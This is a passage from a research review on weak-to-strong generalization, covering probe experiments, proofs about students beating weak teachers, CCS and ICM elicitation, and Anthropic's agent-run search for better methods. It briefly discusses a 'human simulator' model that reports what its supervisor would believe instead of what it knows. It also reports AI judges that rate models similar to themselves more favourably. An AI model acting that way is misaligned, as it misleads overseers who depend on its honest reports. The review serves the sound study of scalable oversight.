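Fine-tuning on flawed labels thus made the correct answers easier to read from the activations, closing 60% of the accuracy gap between the first probe and full fine-tuning. The probe on the weakly trained model was also noticeably more accurate than that model's own output, so the model evidently represented more correct answers than it gave.

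This supports the idea that weak labels can make a concept more salient. But a developer could not use the 78% probe directly, because training it required correct labels. The result also doesn't show that the truth had become more salient than the supervisor's opinion, since the supervisor's answers may have been just as easy to read from the activations. Burns and colleagues list a good definition of salience among the open questions.

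Some of the knowledge was easy to elicit. On seven of the language tasks, prompting the largest models with five correctly labelled examples, without fine-tuning, was often competitive with fine-tuning them on correct labels. Where five examples were enough, the model could probably almost do the task already. With weak labels, fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally beat prompting.

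### Errors that a student can predict

Burns and colleagues name two main ways their experiment may be easier than the real problem. The first is imitation saliency, the concern that future models will predict human errors more easily than GPT-4 could predict a small model's errors. Such a model could more easily become the human simulator of the vault thought experiment.

In an extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's verdict to every question and asked the student what it thought, so the student could imitate its supervisor by repeating one word. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. Real students would have to infer human errors rather than read them in the question, so the drop in PGR could be much smaller. But the gains clearly depended on the supervisor's mistakes being hard to predict.

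### Knowledge that was already in the training data

The other difference is pretraining leakage. GPT-4's training data probably included similar questions and human answers to them. A superhuman model might instead get its most important knowledge from reinforcement learning, or from patterns in text that no person had described, which could make that knowledge harder to elicit.

Burns and colleagues partly addressed this with an experiment on images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were built on DINO models, which learn to represent images without labels. The researchers left each DINO model unchanged and trained a linear probe on its activations, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs. They tested the probes on another 10,000.

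| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student trained on AlexNet's labels | Student trained on correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students did better than AlexNet even though their pretraining included no object names from humans, so leakage of human answers cannot explain the result. But the categories were everyday things, such as animals and household objects, that look different from one another. A model's representations may not distinguish as clearly between programs with and without a subtle security fault.

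*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined what pretraining contributes. It used 471 copies of two open models with about 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining. Each copy learned from a 1-billion-parameter supervisor to predict which responses people preferred for helpfulness or harmlessness. The earliest copies failed to beat the supervisor. Later copies did, and their accuracy then levelled off as pretraining continued.

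Yao and colleagues also found that the student did best when a linear probe could recover the right answers from the pretrained model. In one setting, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in student performance. This agrees with the salience explanation, but the student was itself a linear classifier on frozen activations, so its performance would resemble a probe's to some extent anyway. The study does not separate general ability from leakage either, because a model that has read more text has also seen more human judgments.

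Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that earlier exposure also matters in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its answers. They trained models with little data, with unreliable rewards, or with substitute rewards that needed no correct answers. A 3-billion-parameter model failed to generalize in all three settings, but succeeded after further pretraining on relevant text and fine-tuning on worked-out reasoning. The fine-tuning was necessary, and the extra pretraining strengthened its effect. Results like these make it plausible that GPT-4's familiarity with the test material helped it too.

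### When supervisor and student make the same mistakes

A student may repeat a supervisor's error because it has learned to predict that error, or because it would have made the same mistake anyway. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied shared mistakes of the latter kind by comparing supervisors and students before weak-to-strong training. Their measure corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

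$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree if their errors were independent. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each 90% accurate would agree 82% of the time, since both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree 91% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The full version uses the probabilities the models give to each answer and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

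Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of open models on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks, using the confidence loss. The more similar the two models were at the start, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflected differences in accuracy. After controlling for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, which was still statistically significant. They did not vary similarity independently of other factors, so they could not show that it caused the smaller gains.

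Goel and colleagues then asked whether the student was reporting its own knowledge or learning new things from the supervisor. On questions the supervisor got wrong and the strong ceiling got right, the student was 71.9% accurate, which suggests that training elicited knowledge it already had. On questions the supervisor got right and the ceiling got wrong, it was 42.2% accurate. They attribute the second figure to knowledge that only the supervisor had, but some of it may be luck, because another model trained on correct labels would also get some of the ceiling's mistakes right.

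The strong ceiling may not be a true upper limit. On average, supervisors were 79.2% accurate, students 82.5%, and ceiling models 86.3%. A model that correctly answered every question that either the supervisor or the ceiling model got right would have reached 89.2%. By these averages, the students recovered about 46% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling (the PGR), but only about 33% of the gap between supervisor and the higher figure. On questions that no human can answer, the supervisor has little knowledge to pass on, so any gain would have to come from eliciting what the student already knows.

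A supervisor's overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how well its student will do. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a mathematical example in which two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5. The student's error is 6 with the set whose largest mistakes it can represent, and so inherits, and 3 with the other.

Shared mistakes may become more common as models improve. Goel and colleagues tested 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions, grouped the models by accuracy, and compared each with models of similar ability from other developers. The more capable models' mistakes were more alike, even after the study corrected for accuracy. If the trend continues, a model that supervises a student model will have fewer useful corrections to offer. The study did not include people, whose errors may overlap less with those of the models they supervise.

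Similarity also affects argument-based oversight when a model replaces the human judge. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' answers were correct, and each gave higher scores to models that resembled it. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the same questions (51% versus 41%).

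## Proofs about when a student surpasses its teacher

OpenAI's experiments showed that a strong student often beats its weak supervisor (often called the teacher in this literature), but they gave no rule for predicting when. Since 2024, researchers have proved theorems that give such rules for simplified models. The theorems differ in how they explain why a student trained to match its supervisor would not learn some of the supervisor's mistakes, but all the explanations depend on what the student can represent.

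### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) treats a pretrained model as a fixed representation, which turns each input into a list of numbers, followed by a simple function of those numbers, such as a weighted sum. Fine-tuning changes only the function. The task is to predict a quantity, for example how dangerous a program is.

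Let $D(f,g)$ be the average squared difference between the predictions of $f$ and $g$. If $f^*$ is the truth, $f_w$ the weak supervisor and $f_s$ the student trained on its labels, the theorem states

$$D(f_s, f^*) \le D(f_w, f^*) - D(f_s, f_w)$$

The last term, the misfit, is how much the student still disagrees with its supervisor after training. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12.

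The proof is geometric. It treats each function as a point and $D$ as the squared distance between points. The theorem assumes that the set of functions the student can learn contains the true function and is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. Training picks the point in the set closest to the supervisor.

The supervisor, the student and the truth form a triangle. If the angle at the student were less than 90 degrees, a small step from the student towards the truth would stay inside the set and land closer to the supervisor. That is impossible because the student is already the closest point in the set to the supervisor, so the angle is at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances, so in the example $0.20 \ge 0.08 + D(f_s, f^*)$.

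The student's features must therefore be able to express the truth but not all of the supervisor's mistakes. If they could express all of the mistakes, the student that best fit the labels would reproduce the supervisor exactly, so the misfit would be zero and the theorem would guarantee only that the student does no worse. Disagreement with the supervisor has no value in itself, since the theorem applies only to a student that has matched the labels as closely as it can.

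Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for students that can only approximate the truth and see a limited number of labels. This version adds error terms that could easily cancel the gain. One term is proportional to the square root of the error of the best function available to the student. If that error is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, which is more than the misfit in the example. Another term shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels.

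One test of the idea used a pretrained model as the student and much smaller models as supervisors to predict properties of molecules. Under idealised conditions, the student's error should be no higher than the supervisor's error minus the misfit. On one dataset, the student's error exceeded this limit for all eight supervisors, by between 0.04 and 0.17. For the best supervisor, the limit was 0.90 and the student's error was 1.07. The supervisor with the lowest limit still produced the best student. A developer could use this rule to choose between students, but would need correct labels to measure the supervisors' errors.

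Disagreement can also mean that the student is less accurate than its teacher. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models so that the better one supervised the other, the student's loss in accuracy matched its misfit with the teacher. The same thing happened without a swap when they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. With less data, the eight-layer student learned a worse representation than its two-layer teacher.

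Li and Cai show how much depends on the assumption that the student can express the truth. They construct two situations with the same inputs, supervisor labels and student, and a misfit of 1 in both. Only the truth differs, and the student cannot fully express it in either case. The student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's in one situation and 3 lower in the other. Even with unlimited unlabelled data, a developer could not tell which situation they were in.

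Later work relaxes the other assumptions. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the bound to classification with cross-entropy. When the student's set of functions is not convex, they analyse blends of several strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as the number of models grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) avoids the projection argument but also leaves a residual term, which reduces the guaranteed gain. Its analysis suggests that averaging several supervisors would shrink this term.

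### Wrong labels with correctly labelled neighbours

The misfit bound quantifies how much a student improves but does not identify which mistakes it corrects. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) addresses this gap for classification, using the idea that a student tends to treat similar examples alike.

Suppose engineers review 21 nearly identical programs that all leak files, and they correctly flag twenty but pass one. A student that gives all 21 the same answer contradicts one label if it flags them and twenty if it passes them, so training favours flagging them, which corrects the engineers' mistake. If the engineers had passed fifteen, training would favour passing all 21, and the student would also get wrong the six that the engineers had flagged correctly.

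The theorem makes this precise with a property called expansion. Two examples are neighbours if they are close together in some representation, or if one is a paraphrase of the other. Take all examples with the same true answer, and split them into those the supervisor labelled correctly and those it got wrong. With an expansion of $c = 0.8$, any set containing half of the correctly labelled examples must have neighbours among at least 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. (The theorem needs this only for sets above a minimum size that the student could get right.) Let $\alpha$ be the share of wrong labels. For a student that always gives neighbours the same answer, and that fits the labels closely enough,

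$$\text{student error} \le \text{disagreement with the labels} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong, the student disagrees with 17% of all the labels, and $c$ is 0.8. The student's error is then at most $0.17 - 0.04 = 0.13$. With no expansion, the bound would be 0.37, which is higher than the supervisor's error of 0.20. If the student sometimes gives neighbours different answers, the bound includes an extra term. A more general version of the theorem covers students that treat most neighbours alike most of the time.

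Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. The supervisor was a crude rule that called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a model that represents the meaning of a text. These were its worst results in five runs, on reviews that the rule had labelled:

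| True sentiment | Rule's error | Measured expansion | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

As the bound had suggested, the student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but, on balance, none on positive ones. It also did much better than guessing on reviews that contained neither word, with error rates of 16% on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones.

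The student's representation of the text was essential. A student that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce the rule exactly, including its mistakes. SentenceBERT places a review near its paraphrases, so the student could not easily change its answer when only one word changed.

Measuring expansion requires correct labels to identify which of the supervisor's labels are wrong. It also requires a way to produce neighbours, for which Lang and colleagues had language models write paraphrases. Finding the set of examples with the worst expansion is computationally intractable, so they estimated it with a heuristic. Developers could use a similar method to study a task with an answer key, but not to certify a task without one.

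### Finding one direction in a known subspace

The misfit bound assumes a fixed representation, so it cannot explain the improvement that Burns and colleagues measured with probes after fine-tuning on weak labels. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses a small network whose features change during training.

They represent each input as a point $x$ in a space of $d$ dimensions, and suppose that the true reward is a sum of contributions from several tasks:

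$$r^*(x) = \sum_{k} r_k^*(\theta_k^\top x)$$

Each $\theta_k$ is a direction, and task $k$ depends only on how far $x$ lies along it. For code, one direction might correspond to leaking private data. During pretraining, the student has learned a smaller subspace of $s$ dimensions that contains this direction, but not the direction itself. The supervisor is a small network that has learned the direction for one task and nothing about the others.

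By the theorem, the student finds the right direction after about $s^{3/2}$ examples, however large $d$ is. For the values used in one simulation, $d = 1{,}024$ and $s = 128$, this is about 1,450 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Among the student's neurons for the task in that simulation, those that started with enough overlap had an alignment of about 0.95 with the true direction after 10,000 training steps (1 is perfect).

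The proof needs favourable conditions:

- Nearly all the training inputs must lie in the relevant subspace. The student generates them itself, which Awano and Suzuki treat as part of what pretraining has taught it.
- The supervisor must already be accurate, with errors no larger than roughly $1/\sqrt{s}$, or 0.09 in the simulation.
- The reward must respond equally to inputs on either side of zero along the target direction.

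The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the student will find the direction more accurately than its supervisor did. Awano and Suzuki say that the student surpasses the supervisor because it learns the target task while keeping skills the supervisor never had. The student keeps these skills if the other tasks occupy more of its neurons than the target task does. The theorem proves that weak labels can elicit latent knowledge, but not that the student corrects the labels.

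For comparison, they trained the same network on correct labels for inputs drawn from all 1,024 dimensions. After 20 million steps, it had not finished learning the target and had overwritten much of its knowledge of a related task. This comparison is little evidence for the value of weak labels, because the weakly trained student also had better-chosen inputs and a different training rule. Correct labels for the same inputs would presumably have worked at least as well. The proof covers only the first layer of the network, so it doesn't establish that the final reward predictions are accurate.

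### What pretraining has to supply

In tests on saved copies of language models, Yao and colleagues found that students overtook their supervisor only after enough pretraining, and they offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, the student has to find a single direction in a high-dimensional space, and a random starting point has almost no overlap with it (typically about 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions). For tasks with no simple overall trend to follow, they adapt an earlier theorem to show that a student starting at random learns essentially nothing from a number of examples proportional to the number of dimensions, even if every label is correct.

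Pretraining can solve this by giving the student a better starting point. Yao and colleagues model pretraining as principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which unlabelled data vary most. If this direction is close enough to the target, the student starts in a region where training on weak labels moves it towards the target. The target therefore has to be prominent in the pretraining data, which is a mathematical counterpart of salience. They could guarantee this improvement only in a region extending 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the target, depending on the network's activation function, but in simulations the region extended to about 50 degrees.

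Their bound on the student's squared distance from the truth approaches

$$\frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}$$

Here $\delta$ sets the size of each training step, $G$ measures the noise in those steps, $\mu$ is the strength of the pull towards the truth, and $\phi$ is the bias caused by the supervisor's mistakes. Smaller steps reduce the first term, but only a less biased supervisor or a stronger pull reduces the second.

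The student in this model could also represent its supervisor exactly, because both have the same mathematical form. In the simulations, students with a good starting point quickly overtook the supervisor, but with further training their error slowly rose back towards the supervisor's level. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) describes a similar reversal in a small image-style network that learns from a simpler one. When data are plentiful, the student corrects labels early in training, but overtraining can then undo some of the gain. This student has no pretraining, so a student can beat its supervisor without it. Yao and colleagues accept this and argue only that pretraining is the main route for language models.

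### Training examples unlike the supervisor's own

Most of these results assume that the supervisor labels the same kind of examples it learned from. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) drops that assumption. A spurious correlation is a pattern that usually accompanies the right answer without determining it, such as the grass behind most photographs of cows. Photographs of animals in front of unusual backgrounds form a minority group.

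In this model, the student always outperforms its supervisor, given enough weakly labelled examples, if the minority makes up the same share of both training sets. If the shares differ, the student can fail to do so even with unlimited examples. Suppose the minority share is 40% in the supervisor's data, 10% in the student's and 50% in the test. If the supervisor and student represent backgrounds in unrelated ways, the part of the error due to backgrounds is proportional to $(0.5-0.4)^2 = 0.01$ for the supervisor and $(0.1-0.4)^2 = 0.09$ for the student. The student then does worse overall if the groups are different enough, even though both can represent the truth. This is because the student learns the supervisor's average behaviour on the student's unbalanced examples, and the supervisor is less reliable on a mix unlike the one it was trained on.

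Experiments on four image datasets followed the same pattern. When the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data, giving the student more balanced examples reduced its gain. Liu and colleagues partly remedied this by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss less sensitive to wrong labels. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

Larger shifts can cause more failures. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025), a supervisor trained on ordinary photographs labeled corrupted ones, and the student trained on those labels ended up less accurate than the supervisor for 11 of 19 kinds of corruption. The paper's remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one as the student trains, starting with examples on which they all agree. RAVEN usually gave the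 most weight to the most accurate supervisor, and it beat the best alternative method by 33% to 57%, depending on the type of task. But it relies on the supervisors making different mistakes. If they all made the same one, the student would learn it from the start, because training begins with the examples they agree on.

### Mistakes that the student can represent

Theory also supports Burns and colleagues' finding that random errors are easier to overcome than systematic ones. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) divides the supervisor's error into variance, which depends on which examples the supervisor happened to see, and bias, which remains after averaging over different sets of examples. If variance dominates, the student's error can always fall faster with more data than the supervisor's does. The student can also reduce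 bias, but only under some conditions.

A student can have much lower error than its supervisor. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks in which only the last layer learns and the student is wider than the supervisor. For one class of targets, the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's, so reducing the supervisor's error tenfold reduces the student's a hundredfold. This matches a lower bound that other researchers had already proved. For other targets and stopping times, the improvement is smaller or absent.

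A simple case shows what happens to a systematic mistake that the student can express. Suppose a student with $d$ features learns a weighted sum from $n$ labels. The labels contain random noise of variance $\tau^2$ and a systematic error that contributes $b$ to the average squared error. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) derives the student's expected error:

$$b + \frac{\tau^2 d}{n - d - 1}$$

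With 100 features, $\tau^2 = 1$ and $b = 0.05$, about 1,100 labels give an error of 0.15 and about 10,100 give 0.06. No number of labels brings it below 0.05.

Human errors could be systematic in a way that the student can learn. Suppose security engineers pass any program that uses a well-known encryption library, even if the program misuses it. A student that represents this habit clearly could fit their labels with little or no misfit. The most similar programs would have the same wrong label, so the student could not use them to correct the error. The engineers' bias would also pull the student away from the truth, however well pretraining had prepared it. None of these theorems guarantees that the student would do better than the engineers in this case.

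Correct labels would expose the problem, whether they came from experts or from the kind of better-informed judges that theorems about debate are meant to provide. Li and Cai show that choosing between supervisors can take few labels, because the number needed depends on how many differences between the resulting students remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation. But they also show that randomly chosen labels may miss rare cases. If one program in 10,000 misuses the library, experts who check 1,000 programs at random have about a 90% chance of seeing no misuse.

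## Anthropic's experiments with no labels and with weak labels

Because a student can learn its supervisor's systematic mistakes, one alternative is to train it without the supervisor's labels. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere fine-tuned models on labels the models had generated themselves. In 2026, a second Anthropic project tested label-free training, weak labels and model-written critiques on the same data. Both projects drew on an earlier attempt to read answers directly from a model's internal activity.

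### Reading answers from activations

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe on a model's activations without using any correct answers. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The researchers write out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the model's activations for each version. They then subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the effect of the final word, so the remaining difference within each pair should depend largely on which version is true.

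A linear probe turns the two activations into probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

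CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after calibration, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. When the researchers began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall, so the model seemed to represent better answers than it gave. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model's behaviour, so the unusual prompt may have confused it rather than led it to imitate mistakes.

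The loss doesn't determine which of its two groups of answers is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the higher accuracy. This requires correct labels, though they describe a way to avoid needing them in principle.

### Probes that find the most prominent feature

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can have a perfect CCS loss without tracking knowledge. For any property that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an odd number of letters, a probe has zero loss if it outputs $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ for one group and the reverse for the other. But the proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to compute the property, and training may still produce a probe that tracks the truth if the truth is more salient.

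They therefore tested what probes learn when a dataset contains a distraction. In one experiment, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and recorded the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy in predicting whether a review was positive dropped to 50%, and many of the CCS probes predicted the random word perfectly.

In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted that opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the answer being tested. In a subtler prompt, Alice was described as always giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Although the CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, almost half of them then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies.

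The consistency requirement seems to contribute little even without distractions. CCS makes much the same predictions as principal component analysis, a simpler method without that requirement. In the original experiments, principal component analysis scored 70.1%, about one point less than CCS.

Farquhar and colleagues expect a model to have many truth-like features, contrary to one defence of CCS, which holds that there are probably only a few and that researchers could list them all and identify the right one. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, and any of these may be as consistent as the model's own knowledge. The human simulator in the vault thought experiment poses the same difficulty, because a supervisor's beliefs would also be logically consistent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing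 of Knowledge* (2024), which tries to repair CCS, notes that normalisation removes the most salient difference within each pair, the added word, but that the next most salient difference need not be knowledge.

### Searching for labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a second requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

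$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}\big) - I(D)$$

Here $P$ is the pretrained model's probability, $I(D)$ counts contradictions between labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The researchers supply simple rules for what counts as a contradiction, such as that two different answers to the same math problem cannot both be right. Without such rules, the search can score well by giving every example the same label.

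Suppose the examples are four claims: that honesty is more harmless than lying, that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests, and the reverse of each. The rules require exactly one claim in each pair to be true, which leaves four possible labellings. Labelling honesty and correct code as more harmless scores well because the model assigns each of these labels a higher probability when it is given the other. Reversing every label would also satisfy the rules, but the model assigns that labelling a lower probability. ICM can therefore distinguish true from false without the extra step that CCS needs.

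Checking every possible labelling is infeasible, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and assigns the label that the model finds most likely given the rest. It can also pick an example that already has a label, which lets it correct earlier mistakes.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries every consistent combination for that pair and keeps the one with the best score.
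4. It accepts the change if the score rises by some amount $\Delta$. If the score falls, it accepts with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $T$ starts at 10 and shrinks.

A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the start, but less than 1% once $T$ has fallen to 1. This lets the search recover from poor early choices. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

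The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on the resulting labels:

| Task | Fine-tuned on reference labels | Fine-tuned on ICM's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% (one person's judgment each) | 68.0% | 53.0% |

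In the last task, the answer key was a majority vote of four people. The model predicted that consensus better with ICM's labels than with individual people's judgments, but this doesn't show that it knew anything people could not judge. A test with pairs of blog posts came closer to showing such knowledge. When asked which of two posts a man had written, people were right 60% of the time, while Llama was right 79.7% of the time with ICM's labels and 80.5% with correct labels.

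ICM's labels also worked better than equally inaccurate labels made by adding random errors to correct ones. This is the reverse of OpenAI's finding that students overcame random errors more easily than a weak supervisor's errors. Wen, Ankner and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the labels' errors are mistakes the model would tend to make anyway.

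ICM did no better than guessing when the researchers chose an arbitrary preference, for poems containing the word "sun", and asked Llama only which of two poems was better. Llama could easily recognise the word, but nothing in the task connected it with quality, and ICM uses no labels that could have shown the connection.

### A Claude assistant trained without human labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet, from 5,000 pairs of responses. They then used the reward model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

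The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they would not reveal faults that the scoring model also missed. The label-free reward model was less accurate on average than the one trained on human labels. On two difficult test sets, the accuracy of most of the reward models was close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

People still supplied some supervision by choosing the task description, which was that one output is "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other. Wen, Ankner and colleagues say that people would also have to check whether the model interprets such descriptions as intended, and suggest scalable oversight techniques for this. People would then use critique to check what the model means by a concept rather than to provide every label.

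### Simpler methods and harder datasets

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues investigated which part of ICM mattered. They asked the base model for its answers, changed those that contradicted a more confident answer, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting labels. This almost matched training on correct labels for the mathematics and helpfulness tasks, although the method never measured how well the labels predicted one another. For helpfulness, showing the model a single example with a random label worked nearly as well as showing it several correctly labelled examples.

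Wen, Ankner and colleagues had considered mutual predictability the main reason for ICM's success. These results suggest instead that the models' abilities on these tasks were easy to elicit and that the contradiction rules contributed more. Someone who replicated the method reached a similar view in a comment on the forum post *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*. Shrivastava and colleagues also found that CCS did about as well as a probe modelled on ICM, although CCS had done poorly in the original comparison.

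The rules revealed some correct answers in the test of common misconceptions. They treated two responses to a question as consistent only if their labels matched when the correct labels matched and differed when the correct labels differed. If all the responses to a question were false and one was obviously so, the rules forced the rest to be labeled false too. Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results on the other two tasks they tried, even with the original settings. On the helpfulness data, the labels' accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and a developer without correct labels could not have known when to stop.

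*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It analyses ICM, debate and repeated self-labelling as ways to make a model's answers more probable when taken together. Its central theorem is that self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model approximates the process that generates the data well. By the same reasoning, a false belief that fits well with everything else the model has learned could survive any of these methods.

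In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, repeated self-labelling and other methods on less convenient data. Most methods sorted political statements by political leaning even when the prompt was about truth, and sorted online comments by toxicity instead of the property specified in the prompt. When the researchers mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer, repeated self-labelling marked every liberal opinion as true.

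The dataset most like the security engineers' problem consisted of sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. Unsupervised methods did poorly even when half the examples were malicious, partly because they picked up features such as length. They often did worse when 1% or none of the examples were malicious, which is closer to what a developer would have in practice.

Canavan and colleagues also trained a probe on the CCS loss and on correct labels for an easy task at the same time. This sometimes helped, as did averaging many probes, but no method did well on all three kinds of data. They did not test weak-to-strong training. They warn that an elicitation method could fail unnoticed, because people would use it where they had no labels to check it against.

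### Weak labels, no labels and critiques on the same data

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues compared the main approaches directly and then had AI agents look for better ones. The weak teacher was a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, and the student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model. The student had to judge which of two chat responses people preferred, whether a mathematics solution was correct, and whether a program was correct. Each task included a second test set that was harder or came from another source.

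Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods. The first trained the student on all the weak labels, and the second only on the labels the teacher was confident about. The third did not use the teacher and elicited labels from the untrained student's own answers. The fourth, critic training, used reinforcement learning to train the student to write critiques that helped the teacher judge, so it is a simple form of argument-based oversight. The fifth comparison was a carefully written prompt with no training.

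Most of these methods recovered only about a fifth of the performance gap. The agents' best method, developed on the chat data, did much better:

| Data | PGR of human-tuned methods | PGR of the agents' best method |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences | 0.23 for the best | 0.97 |
| Mathematics | Mostly around 0.2 | 0.94 |
| Coding | Roughly 0.24 for the best | 0.47 |

According to the study's graphs, the best human-tuned method on chat was an implementation of OpenAI's weak-to-strong training, so label-free elicitation and critic training did no better there. This is weak evidence against critique in general, because the critic was a small model and its judge, with half a billion parameters, may have been unable to follow a good criticism. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also report that methods based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on models of this size but might work on more capable ones.

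In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model instead comments on the strong model's answers. A frozen copy of the strong model answers after seeing the comment, and the strong model learns to respond the same way without it. The weak model has to give useful hints, but it doesn't have to give a correct answer or, as in critic training, reach the right verdict.

The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each wrote code and trained models in its own workspace, and they shared findings through a forum. A server scored their predictions against correct labels that they could not see. In five days, or 800 agent-hours, they raised the chat PGR to 0.97 for about \$18,000. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. Without those suggestions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human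 result, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

### A truth probe and a test of order

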